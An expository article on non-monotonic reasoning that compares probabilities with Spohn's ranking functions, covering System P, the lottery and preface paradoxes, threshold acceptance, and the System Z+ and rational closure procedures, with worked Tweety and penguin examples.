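# Probabilities and plausibility rankings in default reasoning and belief revision: what each does well and whether they can be combined

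## Two ways to grade uncertain possibilities

Default reasoning means drawing conclusions from rules that have exceptions, such as "birds fly". Belief revision means changing one's beliefs when new information contradicts them. The two often occur together, as when someone hears that Tweety is a bird and concludes that Tweety flies, then learns that Tweety is a penguin and retracts that conclusion while still believing that birds fly. Classical logic doesn't allow the retraction, because whatever follows from a set of premises still follows when more premises are added. One remedy is to grade possibilities by how normal they are, so that a flying bird is more normal than a grounded bird, but a grounded penguin is more normal than a flying penguin.

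People also grade possibilities to decide what to do. Suppose a zoo can put a net over Tweety's enclosure for £100 and would lose £2,000 if Tweety flew away. On average, the net pays for itself only if the chance of escape without it is above one in twenty. Knowing that it would be surprising for Tweety to fly does not tell the zoo whether to buy the net. The standard approach is to choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the act's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Wolfgang Spohn, who devised ranking theory, grants in *A Survey of Ranking Theory* (2009) that probability seems to have a clear advantage here, though he also notes attempts to build a decision theory on ranks.

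### Worlds, propositions and probabilities

Probabilities and rankings both grade sets of possible worlds. A world is one complete way things might be, as far as the question at hand goes. If the question involves only whether Tweety is a bird, is a penguin and flies, there are eight worlds. A proposition is a set of worlds, so "Tweety flies" is the set of four worlds in which Tweety flies. Below, W stands for the set of all worlds, ∅ for the empty set, ¬A for the worlds outside A, A ∩ B for the worlds in both A and B, and A ∪ B for the worlds in at least one of them.

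A probability function p gives every proposition a number that is never negative. It gives W the number 1, and when A and B have no world in common, p(A ∪ B) = p(A) + p(B). The conditional probability of B given A is the share of A's probability that falls within B:

p(B ∣ A) = p(A ∩ B) / p(A), provided p(A) is not 0.

Conditioning on A means discarding the worlds outside A and scaling up the probabilities of the rest until they again sum to 1. Suppose that of 1,000 birds, 940 fly, 50 are grounded by injury or age, and 10 are penguins. The probability that a randomly picked bird flies is 0.94, but given that the bird is a penguin, it is 0. Probabilities can therefore handle exceptions, because the probability of flight can be high given "bird" and low given "bird and penguin".

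People believe some things to be true, believe others to be false and have no opinion on the rest. *A General Non-Probabilistic Theory of Inductive Reasoning* (Spohn 2013, dating from 1990) argues that probability theory has no counterpart to this plain belief. Probability 1 is too strong a standard, because people give up beliefs but conditioning never lowers a probability of 1. A high threshold below 1 also fails, because two propositions can each meet it while their conjunction does not.

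### Plausibility orders and ranking functions

A plausibility order arranges worlds from most to least normal, with ties allowed and no numbers. Huber's *Ranking Theory* sets out three conditions: any two worlds are comparable, the comparison is transitive, and every proposition that contains any worlds has a most normal one among them. A default "if A then normally B" holds when B is true in all the most normal worlds of A. "Birds normally fly" and "penguins normally do not" can both hold because the most normal birds are not penguins.

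A ranking function κ puts numbers on such an order by giving each world a whole number from 0 up, with at least one world at 0. A proposition takes the rank of its lowest-ranked world, and ∅ gets the rank ∞. Ranks are degrees of disbelief, so a higher rank means a more surprising proposition. For an agent who has no idea what Tweety is, Spohn's survey gives the following ranks, chosen only for their intuitive plausibility.

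| | Bird, not a penguin | Bird and penguin | Neither | Penguin, not a bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flies | 0 | 4 | 0 | 11 |
| Does not fly | 2 | 1 | 0 | 8 |

The agent disbelieves A when κ(A) is above 0, and believes A when it disbelieves ¬A, that is, when κ(¬A) is above 0. A rank of 0 for A means only that the agent does not disbelieve A. If ¬A also has rank 0, the agent suspends judgment. In the example, the least surprising world in which Tweety is a penguin has rank 1, so the agent believes with firmness 1 that Tweety is not a penguin. "Tweety is a bird", "Tweety flies" and their negations all have rank 0, so the agent suspends judgment on whether Tweety is a bird and whether Tweety flies.

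Conditional ranks bring out the defaults. The rank of B given A is

κ(B ∣ A) = κ(A ∩ B) − κ(A), provided κ(A) is finite.

Subtracting κ(A) brings the least surprising A-world down to 0, much as dividing by the probability of A brings A's total probability up to 1. The lowest rank among bird worlds is 0, and the lowest among bird worlds where Tweety does not fly is 1. The rank of "does not fly" given "bird" is therefore 1, and the agent believes that Tweety flies if it is a bird. The lowest rank among penguin worlds is 1, and the lowest among penguin worlds where Tweety flies is 4. The rank of "flies" given "penguin" is therefore 3, and the agent believes, more firmly, that Tweety does not fly if it is a penguin.

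The "if … then" of elementary logic would not capture this. In that logic, "if Tweety is a penguin, it flies" is true whenever Tweety is not a penguin. Since the agent believes that Tweety is not a penguin, the agent also believes both that conditional and "if Tweety is a penguin, it does not fly." But only the second is one of the agent's conditional beliefs.

The agent believes A exactly when A contains every world of rank 0. At least one such world always exists, so the beliefs are consistent. Any proposition that follows from several beliefs also contains every world of rank 0, so the belief set (the propositions the agent believes outright) is closed under logic. Spohn adds in his survey that the threshold need not be 0. One could require a rank above 5, say, before speaking of belief or disbelief, and the belief set would still be consistent and closed.

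### The two sets of laws

The laws of ranks have the same form as the laws of probability, but with addition replaced by the minimum, multiplication by addition, and division by subtraction.

| | Probability | Ranking function |
|---|---|---|
| All worlds, no worlds | p(W) = 1, p(∅) = 0 | κ(W) = 0, κ(∅) = ∞ |
| A and its negation | p(A) + p(¬A) = 1 | κ(A) = 0 or κ(¬A) = 0, or both |
| A or B | p(A ∪ B) = p(A) + p(B), if A and B do not overlap | κ(A ∪ B) = min{κ(A), κ(B)}, overlap or not |
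| A and B | p(A ∩ B) = p(A) × p(B ∣ A) | κ(A ∩ B) = κ(A) + κ(B ∣ A) |
| B given A | p(A ∩ B) / p(A) | κ(A ∩ B) − κ(A) |
| Bayes' theorem | p(A ∣ B) = p(A) × p(B ∣ A) / p(B) | κ(A ∣ B) = κ(A) + κ(B ∣ A) − κ(B) |

The law for "A or B" makes sense because an agent who disbelieves both A and B should also disbelieve that either is true, but no more firmly than the less surprising of the two. In the example, the law for "A and B" gives a flying penguin rank 4, which is the 1 for Tweety's being a penguin plus the 3 for Tweety's flying if it is a penguin.

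Ranks also support inference from effects to causes. Suppose the agent learns that Tweety is a bird and does not fly. Two worlds remain, one where Tweety is a penguin, with rank 1, and one where Tweety is a non-penguin that does not fly, with rank 2. Subtracting 1 from each gives them ranks 0 and 1, so the agent, who at first disbelieved that Tweety was a penguin, now believes it.

The parallel extends to independence. Two propositions A and B are independent in a ranking when their ranks add up to the rank of A ∩ B, and the same holds if either or both are replaced by their negations. According to Spohn's survey, translating a theorem about probability in this way is almost guaranteed to yield a theorem about ranks. The known exceptions include some facts about conditional independence between sets of variables.

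### Three levels of precision

Rankings grade possibilities by how normal or surprising they are, but only the plausibility order does this without numbers. Ranking functions, like probabilities, use arithmetic, and the differences between ranks carry information that an order lacks.

In the Tweety table, the agent believes with firmness 3 (the gap between 4 and 1) that penguins do not fly, and with firmness 2 (the gap between 2 and 0) that other birds do. Lowering the rank of the flying penguin from 4 to 3 makes the two beliefs equally firm, but the order of the eight worlds stays the same and every default that held before still holds. An order is enough to determine what the agent should conclude from any one piece of information, but it doesn't represent the relative sizes of the gaps, which matter when reports of differing reliability come in one after the other. Spohn's main complaint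 against orders without numbers, in his 1990 paper, is that they run into trouble with repeated changes of belief and offer no equally adequate notion of independence.

Huber defines ranks in terms of testimony. If an agent disbelieves A with a rank of 3, at least three sources would have to report A before the agent gave up the disbelief, assuming the agent considers the sources independent and only minimally reliable. Using such a source as the unit is a convention. Doubling every rank would leave all beliefs and conditional beliefs unchanged, so ranks are at best measurements on a ratio scale, like lengths, with a fixed zero and an arbitrary unit.

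Probabilities, unlike ranks, must sum to 1. They also allow finer distinctions, since two worlds of the same rank may differ in probability by a factor of three. More importantly, probabilities add up, so a hundred unlikely ways for Tweety to escape may together make an escape likely, whereas a hundred worlds of rank 2 form a proposition that still has rank 2.

### The origins of ranking theory

Ranking theory has two lines of descent, one through probability and one through belief revision. The philosopher Ernest Adams developed a probabilistic logic of conditionals in which "if A then B" means that the probability of B given A is within an infinitesimal of 1. An infinitesimal is a positive quantity smaller than every ordinary positive number. Spohn started from belief revision. In *Ranking Functions, AGM Style*, he identifies the Swedish philosopher Peter Gärdenfors's early work on belief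 revision as the direct ancestor and lists Adams among several precursors of whom he was only partly aware. Ranking functions first appeared in Spohn's 1983 Habilitation thesis (the German post-doctoral qualification), under the name "ordinal conditional functions".

The economist George Shackle had already published functions of "potential surprise" in 1949 that obey the same minimum law, but they differ from Spohn's in how they treat conditional ranks. Spohn's *Isaac Levi's Potentially Surprising Epistemological Picture* reports that Shackle briefly considered the subtraction rule and rejected it. Shackle made the surprise of "A and B" the larger of two values, whereas Spohn adds them. That choice left Shackle without a workable account of how surprise changes with information, and for Spohn, providing such an account is the whole purpose of having ranks.

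The current name came from the computer scientists Moisés Goldszmidt and Judea Pearl, who brought the theory into artificial intelligence. Spohn's theory requires a rank for every world before reasoning can begin. A person who knows only that birds normally fly does not have these ranks, so Goldszmidt and Pearl devised a procedure that computes them from the rules. Ranking functions are still used for this purpose. *Towards Non-Monotonic Entailment in Propositional Defeasible Standpoint Logic* (2026), for example, uses them to define which conclusions follow from a set of defaults.

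### Ranks as exponents of a small probability

Goldszmidt and Pearl (2013) also gave ranks a probabilistic reading in *Reasoning With Qualitative Probabilities Can Be Tractable*, which first appeared in 1992. In their example, the probability that a new book on a desk is about astrology is below one in a million, but a zodiac sign on page 1 raises it to about 0.999. Because probabilities can change this much and most everyday decisions have little at stake, knowing the order of magnitude may be enough. They write the probability of each world as a polynomial in a very small number ε, and take the rank to be the lowest power of ε that occurs. A world with probability 1 − 3ε has rank 0, and one with probability ε² − 5ε⁴ has rank 2. In everyday terms, they suggest, an agent believes the negation of a proposition of rank 1, strongly believes the negation at rank 2, and very strongly believes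 it at rank 3.

The laws of ranks follow from ordinary algebra. In a sum such as ε + ε⁴ the second term is negligible, so adding probabilities corresponds to taking the minimum of their ranks. Multiplying powers of ε adds their exponents, and dividing subtracts them. In the Tweety table a penguin has a probability of about ε and a flying penguin about ε⁴, so the probability of flight given "penguin" is about ε³. If ε were 0.01, that would be one in a million. With a fixed ε the match is only approximate, since a hundred worlds of probability 0.0001, each of rank 2, together have probability 0.01, which corresponds to rank 1 rather than 2. The match becomes exact when ε is infinitesimal. Spohn states the result for finitely many propositions: for any ranking function and any infinitesimal z, there is a probability function, which may take infinitesimal values, such that the probability of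 B given A is of the same order as zⁿ exactly when the rank of B given A is n.

Spohn doesn't think ranks are just probabilities in another notation, and some of the reasons in the survey are technical. Probabilities with infinitesimal values bring their own complications, and nobody had worked out the reduction in detail or explained why the translation fails in places. Also, the minimum law extends naturally to a union of any number of propositions, while additivity for probabilities normally extends only to countably many. These points matter little for a finite set of defaults about birds, where the survey itself finds no problem with the two laws.

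The deeper reasons for keeping ranks separate from probabilities are philosophical. A belief is true or false, but a probability of 0.94 is neither. If a rank is the exponent of an infinitesimal, then anyone who believes something even to the lowest degree is almost certain of it and should be ready to stake almost anything on it. Spohn objects that people would bet their lives on very few of their many beliefs. This is a strong objection to identifying belief with infinitesimal doubt. It has less force against Goldszmidt and Pearl, who offer the ε reading as a model of how people abstract from numerical probabilities and accept the result as tentatively true, which does not require near certainty. The arithmetic is the same on either view. Spohn prefers to develop the two theories separately while keeping the parallel in mind, but admits he would be glad to be corrected.

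## Why conclusions that are each probable cannot always be joined

Someone who believes that Tweety flies and that Tweety sings would normally conclude that Tweety does both. This inference is always valid when belief is based on ranks, but it can fail when belief is based on probabilities. Much of the disagreement over which measure suits default reasoning is about this inference.

### The rules of System P

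Some rules for deriving new defaults from old ones have wide support, even among people who disagree about what defaults mean. Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor discussed these rules in 1990, and the rules are now called System P (for "preferential") or the KLM properties. Below, A → B means "if A then normally B".

| Rule | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexivity | A → A | Birds are normally birds. |
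| Left logical equivalence | If A and A′ are equivalent, A → B gives A′ → B | The wording of the condition makes no difference. |
| Right weakening | If B entails C, A → B gives A → C | Whatever follows from a normal conclusion is a normal conclusion too. |
| AND | A → B and A → C give A → B ∩ C | Two normal conclusions hold together. |
| OR | A → C and B → C give A ∪ B → C | What is normal in each of two cases is normal when either may obtain. |
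| Cautious monotonicity | A → B and A → C give A ∩ B → C | Learning what one expected anyway does not overturn a conclusion. |

By the last rule, if birds normally fly and normally sing, then singing birds normally fly. System P does not let us infer "penguins normally fly" from "birds normally fly", because birds are not normally penguins.

In *Plausibility Measures and Default Reasoning*, Friedman and Halpern review several accounts of defaults on which a default follows from others exactly when the six rules of System P derive it. With ranking functions, A → B holds when A ∩ B has a lower rank than A ∩ ¬B. Possibility measures give each world a number between 0 and 1, and a proposition takes the highest number among its worlds. A → B then holds when A ∩ B is more possible than A ∩ ¬B. A preference order yields defaults in the same way as a plausibility order but may leave some worlds incomparable.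 The fourth account, ε-semantics, goes back to Adams and uses a sequence of probability functions rather than a single one. A → B holds when the probability of B given A tends to 1 along the sequence.

These accounts have little in common on the surface, but Judea Pearl remarked of preference orders and ε-semantics in 1989 that "two totally different interpretations of defaults yield identical sets of conclusions".

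### Why no threshold works

A simpler probabilistic reading takes "normally" to mean "more often than not", so that A → B holds when the probability of B given A is above one half. Friedman and Halpern give a small example in which this reading violates both AND and cautious monotonicity. In a version with ten birds, two fly and sing, four fly but do not sing, and four sing but do not fly. Six fly and six sing, so these birds normally fly and normally sing. But only two do both, so AND fails. Cautious monotonicity also fails, because only two of the six singing birds fly.

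The OR rule also fails. Suppose three birds are both spotted and crested, and all three fly. Two more are only spotted, two are only crested, and none of these four flies. Three of the five spotted birds fly, and so do three of the five crested ones, but they are the same three birds, so only three of the seven birds with either feature fly.

Raising the threshold does not help, as the philosopher Henry Kyburg showed with the lottery paradox, first published in 1961. His 1997 paper *Probabilistic Acceptance* (Kyburg 2013) states it for any threshold 1 − ε, using a fair lottery with one winner and at least 1/ε tickets. For a threshold of 0.99, a hundred tickets are enough. Each ticket has a 0.99 chance of losing, so the agent accepts that each ticket will lose. By the AND rule, the agent must then accept that all the tickets will lose, while knowing that one will win.

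With a ranking, the agent cannot believe of every ticket that it will lose, so the contradiction does not arise. Some ticket must win, so at least one of the propositions "ticket 1 wins", "ticket 2 wins" and so on has rank 0. If the lottery is fair and the ranking treats the tickets alike, they all have rank 0. The agent then has no opinion on whether ticket 1 will lose, however many tickets there are.

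### The condition that ordinary probability violates

Friedman and Halpern looked for what the accounts that obey System P share and probability lacks. They work with plausibility measures, which give every proposition A a value Pl(A). The values need only be partially ordered, so some may be incomparable, but W has the highest value and ∅ has the lowest, written ⊥. Probabilities are plausibility measures, and so are ranks if a lower rank counts as a higher plausibility. A default A → B holds when Pl(A ∩ B) > Pl(A ∩ ¬B), or trivially when Pl(A) = ⊥. Three conditions matter:

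- **A1.** If A is a subset of B, then Pl(A) ≤ Pl(B).
- **A2.** If no two of A, B and C overlap, and Pl(A ∪ B) > Pl(C) and Pl(A ∪ C) > Pl(B), then Pl(A) > Pl(B ∪ C).
- **A3.** If Pl(A) = Pl(B) = ⊥, then Pl(A ∪ B) = ⊥.

Every plausibility measure satisfies A1 by definition, and A1 is enough for the first three rules in the table above. Friedman and Halpern call a measure "qualitative" if it also satisfies A2 and A3.

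A2 is the AND rule restated as a condition on sets. Let A be the birds that fly and sing, B those that only fly, and C those that only sing. "Birds normally fly" means that A ∪ B is more plausible than C, and "birds normally sing" means that A ∪ C is more plausible than B. By A2, A is then more plausible than B ∪ C, so birds normally do both. Birds that do neither don't affect the result, because we can count them in C and recover the two inequalities with A1. Cautious monotonicity follows too: if A is more plausible than B ∪ C, it is more plausible than C alone, so singing birds normally fly. A1 and A2 also imply the OR rule, except when both of its conditions have plausibility ⊥, and A3 covers that case.

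When the set of worlds is finite, rankings, possibility measures and preference orders all satisfy A2, and the same argument proves it for all three. In each, of two propositions that do not overlap, one is more plausible when it contains all the most normal worlds in their union. If A ∪ B is more plausible than C, none of the most normal worlds in A ∪ B ∪ C lies in C. If A ∪ C is also more plausible than B, none of them lies in B either. They must then all lie in A, so A is more plausible than B ∪ C.

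In ε-semantics, A ∪ B is more plausible than C when C's share of the combined probability of A, B and C tends to 0 along the sequence. If B's share also tends to 0, then the sum of B's and C's shares tends to 0, and A's share tends to 1.

A single probability function usually fails A2 because two alternatives can each be less probable than everything else combined, yet together be more probable than what remains. Among the ten birds, B and C each have probability 0.4, less than the 0.6 that remains, but together they have 0.8 against A's 0.2. Some probability functions do satisfy A2, such as the big-stepped distributions in *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (2025), where each world is more probable than all less probable worlds combined.

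### Why such different accounts agree

Two theorems in Friedman and Halpern's paper explain the coincidence that struck Pearl. Both concern classes of plausibility measures, such as the class of all rankings or of all possibility measures. By the soundness theorem, System P holds throughout a class if and only if every measure in the class is qualitative. All the accounts above meet this condition.

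Soundness does not rule out extra rules in some of these classes. A default follows from others, relative to a class, when it holds in every measure where the others hold, so a class supports extra rules only if it is too small to contain counterexamples to them. Friedman and Halpern call a class "rich" if, for any finite list of mutually exclusive propositions, it contains a measure that puts them in strictly descending order of plausibility, with the last at ⊥. Their second theorem is that a class of qualitative measures is rich if and only if it supports no inference from finitely many defaults beyond those of System P. Richness is a weak condition. A ranking, for example, can assign the listed propositions the ranks 0, 1, 2 and so on, with ∞ for the last. Any account whose measures are qualitative and form a rich class ends up with System P, so the agreement is, in their words, "almost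 inevitable".

The second theorem also shows how hard it is to derive more from defaults than System P allows. Lehmann and Magidor tried to do so by requiring that every two levels in the order of worlds be comparable. Such orders obey a further rule, rational monotonicity: if A → B holds and A → ¬C does not, then A ∩ C → B holds. Yet the same defaults follow from a given list as before, because the rule applies only when some default is known to fail, and the list gives only defaults that hold. For example, System P does not derive "red birds normally fly" from "birds normally fly", because in some rankings that satisfy the second default, red birds normally do not fly. To get that conclusion, one must assume that colour and flight are independent, or reason from one preferred ranking instead of from all the rankings that fit.

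Friedman and Halpern prove that, for a countable language and every qualitative measure in which W is more plausible than ∅, some sequence of probability functions yields the same defaults. Rankings cannot always do this. Suppose that the probability of a world a shrinks to 0 along a sequence, while all the remaining probability sits on b at odd steps and on c at even steps. In the limit, "b or c" is more plausible than a, but neither b nor c alone is. No ranking can represent this, because a ranking makes a proposition only as plausible as its least surprising world. System P therefore conflicts with using one ordinary distribution and a fixed threshold, not with probability as such.

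Rott (2014), in *Two Concepts of Plausibility in Default Reasoning*, objects that the field uses two notions of plausibility. His own comes from belief revision, where theorists order beliefs by "entrenchment", roughly how reluctant an agent is to give them up. It rests on a condition that resembles A2 but is more general. Neither notion is a special case of the other, though Rott gives translations between them. He argues that his is better motivated philosophically and more modular, meaning that one can adopt weaker rules first and add stronger ones separately. Entrenchment had long suited only the full set of AGM postulates, the standard rules for revising beliefs, until Rott adapted it to the smaller basic set in *Basic entrenchment* (2003). Friedman and Halpern's conditions are less modular, since anyone who accepts A1 and A2 gets cautious monotonicity along with AND. Friedman and Halpern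 themselves note that dropping A1 would allow a separate condition for each rule. Rott's objection does not affect their theorems, but it is a reason not to assume that A2 settles what plausibility means.

### The price of joining beliefs

Another approach starts from belief rather than from defaults. In *Numerical Representations of Acceptance*, a paper from 1995, Dubois and Prade (2013) say that an agent accepts a proposition when the agent has more confidence in it than in its negation. They also require an agent who accepts two propositions to accept their conjunction. Possibility measures meet this requirement, but probabilities generally do not. According to *Comparative Uncertainty, Belief Functions and Accepted Beliefs* (2013), requiring accepted beliefs to be closed under logic yields all the properties of preferential inference. The paper considers the conclusion that closure itself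 may be the mistake, because joining partial beliefs is "not always intuitively plausible".

Suppose a machine has a hundred parts that fail independently, each with probability 0.02. Each part will probably hold, but the probability that they all do is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.13, so the chance that some part fails is about 0.87. Now suppose an agent gives each part's failure a rank of 1. "Some part fails" is the union of the hundred failures, and a union takes the lowest rank of its members, so its rank is also 1. The agent therefore believes that every part will hold, and is as sure of this as it is that any particular part will. With ten parts the chance of some failure is 0.18, and with 35 it passes one half, but the rank stays at 1.

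Different ranks would not solve the problem. As long as the agent disbelieves each failure to any degree, the lowest rank is above 0 and the agent believes that nothing will fail. To believe that some part will fail, the agent would have to give up at least one of its beliefs that a particular part will hold, even though every part is 98% reliable.

The same difficulty arises without numbers. In 1965 the logician David Makinson described an author who has checked and believes every statement in a book, but writes in the preface that some errors surely remain. The author's beliefs cannot all be true, yet each is reasonable. *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (Makinson 2012) considers the ways out. The author could withdraw the preface, which would be overconfident, or delete statements until no serious danger of error remained, which would leave a very thin book.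 Checking everything again is best, but only until it takes too much effort. Kyburg's example from science is harder to escape. A scientist can be sure that any one measurement is accurate to within three standard deviations, and equally sure that at least one of a thousand such measurements is not. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the chance of at least one such error is about 0.93. Often nothing indicates which measurement to reject.

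Defenders of closure can reply that the agent should not have accepted the individual statements. Kyburg answered that applying this reply generally would leave people with almost no beliefs about the world. Suspending judgment also causes practical problems. In Makinson's example, someone watches a friend spend far too much on lottery tickets and says nothing, in the faint hope that a ticket will win.

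Under other proposals, the agent accepts only some of the probable statements, so that the whole set stays consistent. Keith Lehrer suggested accepting a statement only if it is more probable than any statement that conflicts with it. Kyburg tests this on a lottery in which every ticket has a slightly different chance. The agent first accepts that the least likely ticket will lose, then that the next will, and so on, until only the most likely ticket remains. The agent then believes that this ticket will win, although its chance may be tiny. A ranking that put the most likely ticket alone at rank 0 would lead to the same belief. If the agent accepts probable statements one at a time, as long as they remain consistent, the outcome depends on the order in which the agent considers them. Other rules extract a closed belief set from a probability function, such as the stability rule in *Probabilistically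 stable revision and comparative probability* (2025).

### Reasoning without the AND rule

Kyburg's own solution keeps the threshold and gives up closure under conjunction. He called the insistence on joining beliefs in every context "conjunctivitis". In his view, the inconsistency in the lottery is weak. The agent's beliefs cannot all be true together, but no single belief can be a contradiction, since a contradiction has probability 0. *Belief as Willingness to Bet* (2014) contains a logic for threshold beliefs that cannot always be joined, and treats the failure as ordinary arithmetic. If two propositions are independent, and neither is certain or impossible, their conjunction is less probable than either.

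For Kyburg, the right threshold is higher when more is at stake. If the ratio of possible losses to possible gains in an agent's decisions always lies between 1:3 and 3:1, a probability of 0.75 leads to the same choices as certainty, and the agent may as well treat the proposition as true.

An agent who gives up closure can still draw logical conclusions from accepted statements. Whatever follows from a single accepted statement is at least as probable as that statement, so the agent can accept it too. With several premises, the improbabilities at worst add up, so if each of k statements has a probability of at least 1 − ε, their conjunction has a probability of at least 1 − kε, whether or not they are independent. Ten premises with a probability of 0.98 each guarantee a conclusion with a probability of at least 0.8, but a hundred such premises guarantee nothing. *Probabilistic Inference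 and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2013) applies the same idea to arguments by requiring an agent who relies on several premises to be willing to accept their conjunction, and not only each premise.

Makinson accordingly describes AND as a "lossy" rule, like image compression that loses a little quality each time. It is safe to use a few times on premises whose probabilities are well above the threshold. Strengthening a condition is much more dangerous because a single step can reduce a high probability to 0. For example, the probability of flight is 0.94 for birds but 0 for penguins.

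He also criticises ε-semantics for restoring AND without any limit, which he thinks reopens the lottery paradox. But no contradiction arises within ε-semantics, because the tickets' chances of winning add up to 1 at every step of the sequence. They cannot all shrink to 0, so "this ticket will lose" cannot be a default for every ticket. The criticism does apply to anyone who uses the rules of ε-semantics on conclusions with a fixed probability, even one as high as 0.999999.

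Makinson and James Hawthorne studied which rules hold at every fixed threshold. Hawthorne's System O keeps the first three rules of System P and weakens the others.

| System P rule | Weaker rule in System O |
|---|---|
| AND | A → B and A ∩ ¬C → C give A → B ∩ C |
| OR | A → C and B → C give A ∪ B → C, if A and B do not overlap |
| Cautious monotonicity | A → B ∩ C gives A ∩ B → C |

The weaker AND rule has the premise A ∩ ¬C → C, which can hold at a threshold above 0 only if A ∩ ¬C has probability 0. An agent may therefore add C to a conclusion only when C is certain given A, so adding it does not lower the conclusion's probability. The weaker OR rule works because, when A and B do not overlap, the probability of C given A ∪ B is a weighted average of its probabilities given A and given B. The last rule is safe because narrowing A to A ∩ B removes no worlds in which both B and C are true.

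Hawthorne and Makinson conjectured in 2007 that System O yields every safe rule with finitely many premises. Jeff Paris and Richard Simmonds refuted this in 2009 by finding an infinite family of further rules that makes System O complete when added to it. One of the simplest of these rules applies to three propositions, A, B and C, that don't overlap. If D is a normal conclusion from "A or B", from "A or C" and from "B or C", then it is a normal conclusion from "A or B or C". This rule is safe because D takes up at least a share t of the probability of each pair, where t is the threshold. Adding up the three pairs counts each of A, B and C twice, so D also takes up at least a share t of the probability of "A or B or C".

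System P derives all these finite rules and more from six short rules, without using numbers. An agent who reasons by thresholds can believe of each part of the machine that it will work, and also believe that some part will fail, but must keep track of how many uncertain premises each conclusion depends on.

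## Building a ranking from a few default rules

System P cannot derive "red birds normally fly" from "birds normally fly". Lehmann and Magidor (1992), in *What does a conditional knowledge base entail?*, call this gap "particularly annoying". With no information about how colour affects flight, they say, it is sensible to assume that it has no effect. Reasoning from one preferred ranking closes the gap, but a single ranking determines far more than the rules do, so the conclusions depend heavily on how one picks it.

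### The System Z+ procedure

Goldszmidt and Pearl give each rule a strength δ, a whole number from 0 up. A rule A → B of strength δ requires that

κ(A ∩ ¬B) > κ(A ∩ B) + δ.

With δ = 0, this is the condition for the default to hold. Among the rankings that meet the requirement for every rule, Goldszmidt and Pearl choose the one that gives each world the lowest possible rank, so a world is surprising only if the rules require it. Exactly one ranking does this, since any other ranking that fits the rules puts at least one world higher and none lower.

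Their procedure, System Z+, finds this ranking by sorting the rules. A world verifies A → B if A and B are both true in it, and violates the rule if A is true and B is false. A set of rules "tolerates" a rule if some world verifies that rule and violates nothing in the set. The steps are:

1. Find the rules that the whole set tolerates, and give each a priority equal to its strength.
2. Among the rules that still lack a priority, find those that this remaining set tolerates. For each one, take the lowest-ranked world that verifies it without violating any remaining rule, and add the rule's strength to that world's rank.
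3. Give the rule with the lowest total that total as its priority, and return to step 2 until every rule has a priority.

A world that violates no rule has rank 0. Any other world's rank is one more than the highest priority among the rules it violates. If, at some stage, none of the remaining rules is tolerated by the others, no ranking fits them all. This happens with "birds normally fly" and "birds normally do not fly", whatever their strengths.

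### The penguin calculation

Suppose we have three rules of strength 0, "birds fly", "penguins are birds" and "penguins do not fly". The whole set tolerates "birds fly", because a flying bird that is not a penguin violates none of the rules, so "birds fly" gets priority 0. The set tolerates neither penguin rule, because every penguin violates at least one rule: a penguin that is not a bird violates "penguins are birds", a penguin that flies violates "penguins do not fly", and a penguin that is a bird and does not fly violates "birds fly".

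The two penguin rules tolerate each other, because a grounded penguin that is a bird verifies both. That world violates only "birds fly", so it has rank 0 + 1 = 1, and both penguin rules get priority 1. A flying penguin violates a rule of priority 1 and has rank 2. The full ranking is:

| | Bird, not a penguin | Bird and penguin | Neither | Penguin, not a bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flies | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
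| Does not fly | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

A grounded penguin has rank 1 and a flying one has rank 2, so penguins normally do not fly. The rule about penguins overrides the rule about birds without anyone having to specify it, because this follows from requiring all three rules to hold. Changing the strengths of the rules cannot reverse it. If "birds fly" has strength 2, a grounded penguin moves up to rank 3 and a flying one to rank 4. The ranking also implies that red birds normally fly. No rule mentions colour, so a red bird has rank 0 if it flies and rank 1 if it does not.

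These ranks are more cautious than the ones Spohn chose for Tweety. With his ranks, an agent who learns that a bird does not fly concludes that it is a penguin. Here, flightless penguins and other flightless birds tie at rank 1, so the agent suspends judgment about whether the bird is a penguin. Lehmann and Magidor approve of this, because there could be other birds that do not fly.

Strengths matter when two rules conflict and neither is more specific. Suppose Quakers are normally pacifists, Republicans are normally not, and someone is both a Quaker and a Republican. With equal strengths, the person violates one rule of priority 0 whether or not they are a pacifist, so no conclusion follows. If the Quaker rule has strength 1, violating it gives rank 2 and violating the Republican rule gives only rank 1, so the person is probably a pacifist.

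Calling a rule's number its "priority" can mislead. In *What is a Default Priority?*, Boutilier constructs a set in which one rule has a higher number than another but, read strictly, implies it, so any world that violates the lower-numbered rule also violates the higher-numbered one. He proposes measuring a rule's priority by the rank of the least surprising world that violates it. The order stays the same in the penguin example, where "birds fly" gets 1 and each penguin rule gets 2.

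### Rational closure

With all strengths at 0, System Z+ reduces to Pearl's earlier System Z, which yields the same conclusions as Lehmann and Magidor's "rational closure". They use a different method, in which a proposition is exceptional if the rules, read as strict statements, imply that it is false. "Tweety is a penguin" is exceptional for the three penguin rules, because on a strict reading Tweety would both fly and not fly. They then discard every rule whose condition is not exceptional, which removes "birds fly", and test again with the remaining rules. A proposition's rank is the number of rounds of discarding it takes to stop being exceptional. "Tweety is a penguin" takes one round, so it has rank 1, as in the table.

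To justify this choice, Lehmann and Magidor imagine two agents who accept the same rules but extend them differently. One agent can object to a conclusion that only the other draws. The other can reply by pointing to an extra conclusion that the objector draws about a situation the objector considers more normal. A defender of the rational closure can answer every objection from a defender of any rival extension, and can raise at least one that the rival's defender cannot answer. Every finite set of rules has a rational closure. Lehmann and Magidor propose that any reasonable system should yield at least the conclusions in the rational closure, and leave open whether some natural method could yield more.

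### Why penguins do not inherit wings

We can also add the rule "birds normally have wings", again with strength 0. A flying, winged bird that is not a penguin verifies this rule and violates none, so the rule has priority 0. Penguins are birds, so we would expect them to have wings.

A flightless penguin with wings violates only "birds fly" and has rank 1. One without wings also violates "birds have wings", but its rank is still 1 because both rules have priority 0 and only the worst violation counts. Bourne and Parsons, in *Connecting Lexicographic with Maximum Entropy Entailment*, list all sixteen worlds and confirm the tie. Because of this tie, "penguins normally have wings" does not follow. Once an animal is exceptional in one respect, System Z gives no reason to expect it to be normal in others. This problem is called blocked inheritance, or the drowning problem.

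The problem even affects red birds if someone adds the plausible rule "birds are normally not red". A red bird that flies violates only this rule, while one that does not fly also violates "birds normally fly". Both rules have priority 0, so both birds have rank 1. "Red birds normally fly" therefore no longer follows, although the new rule has nothing to do with flight.

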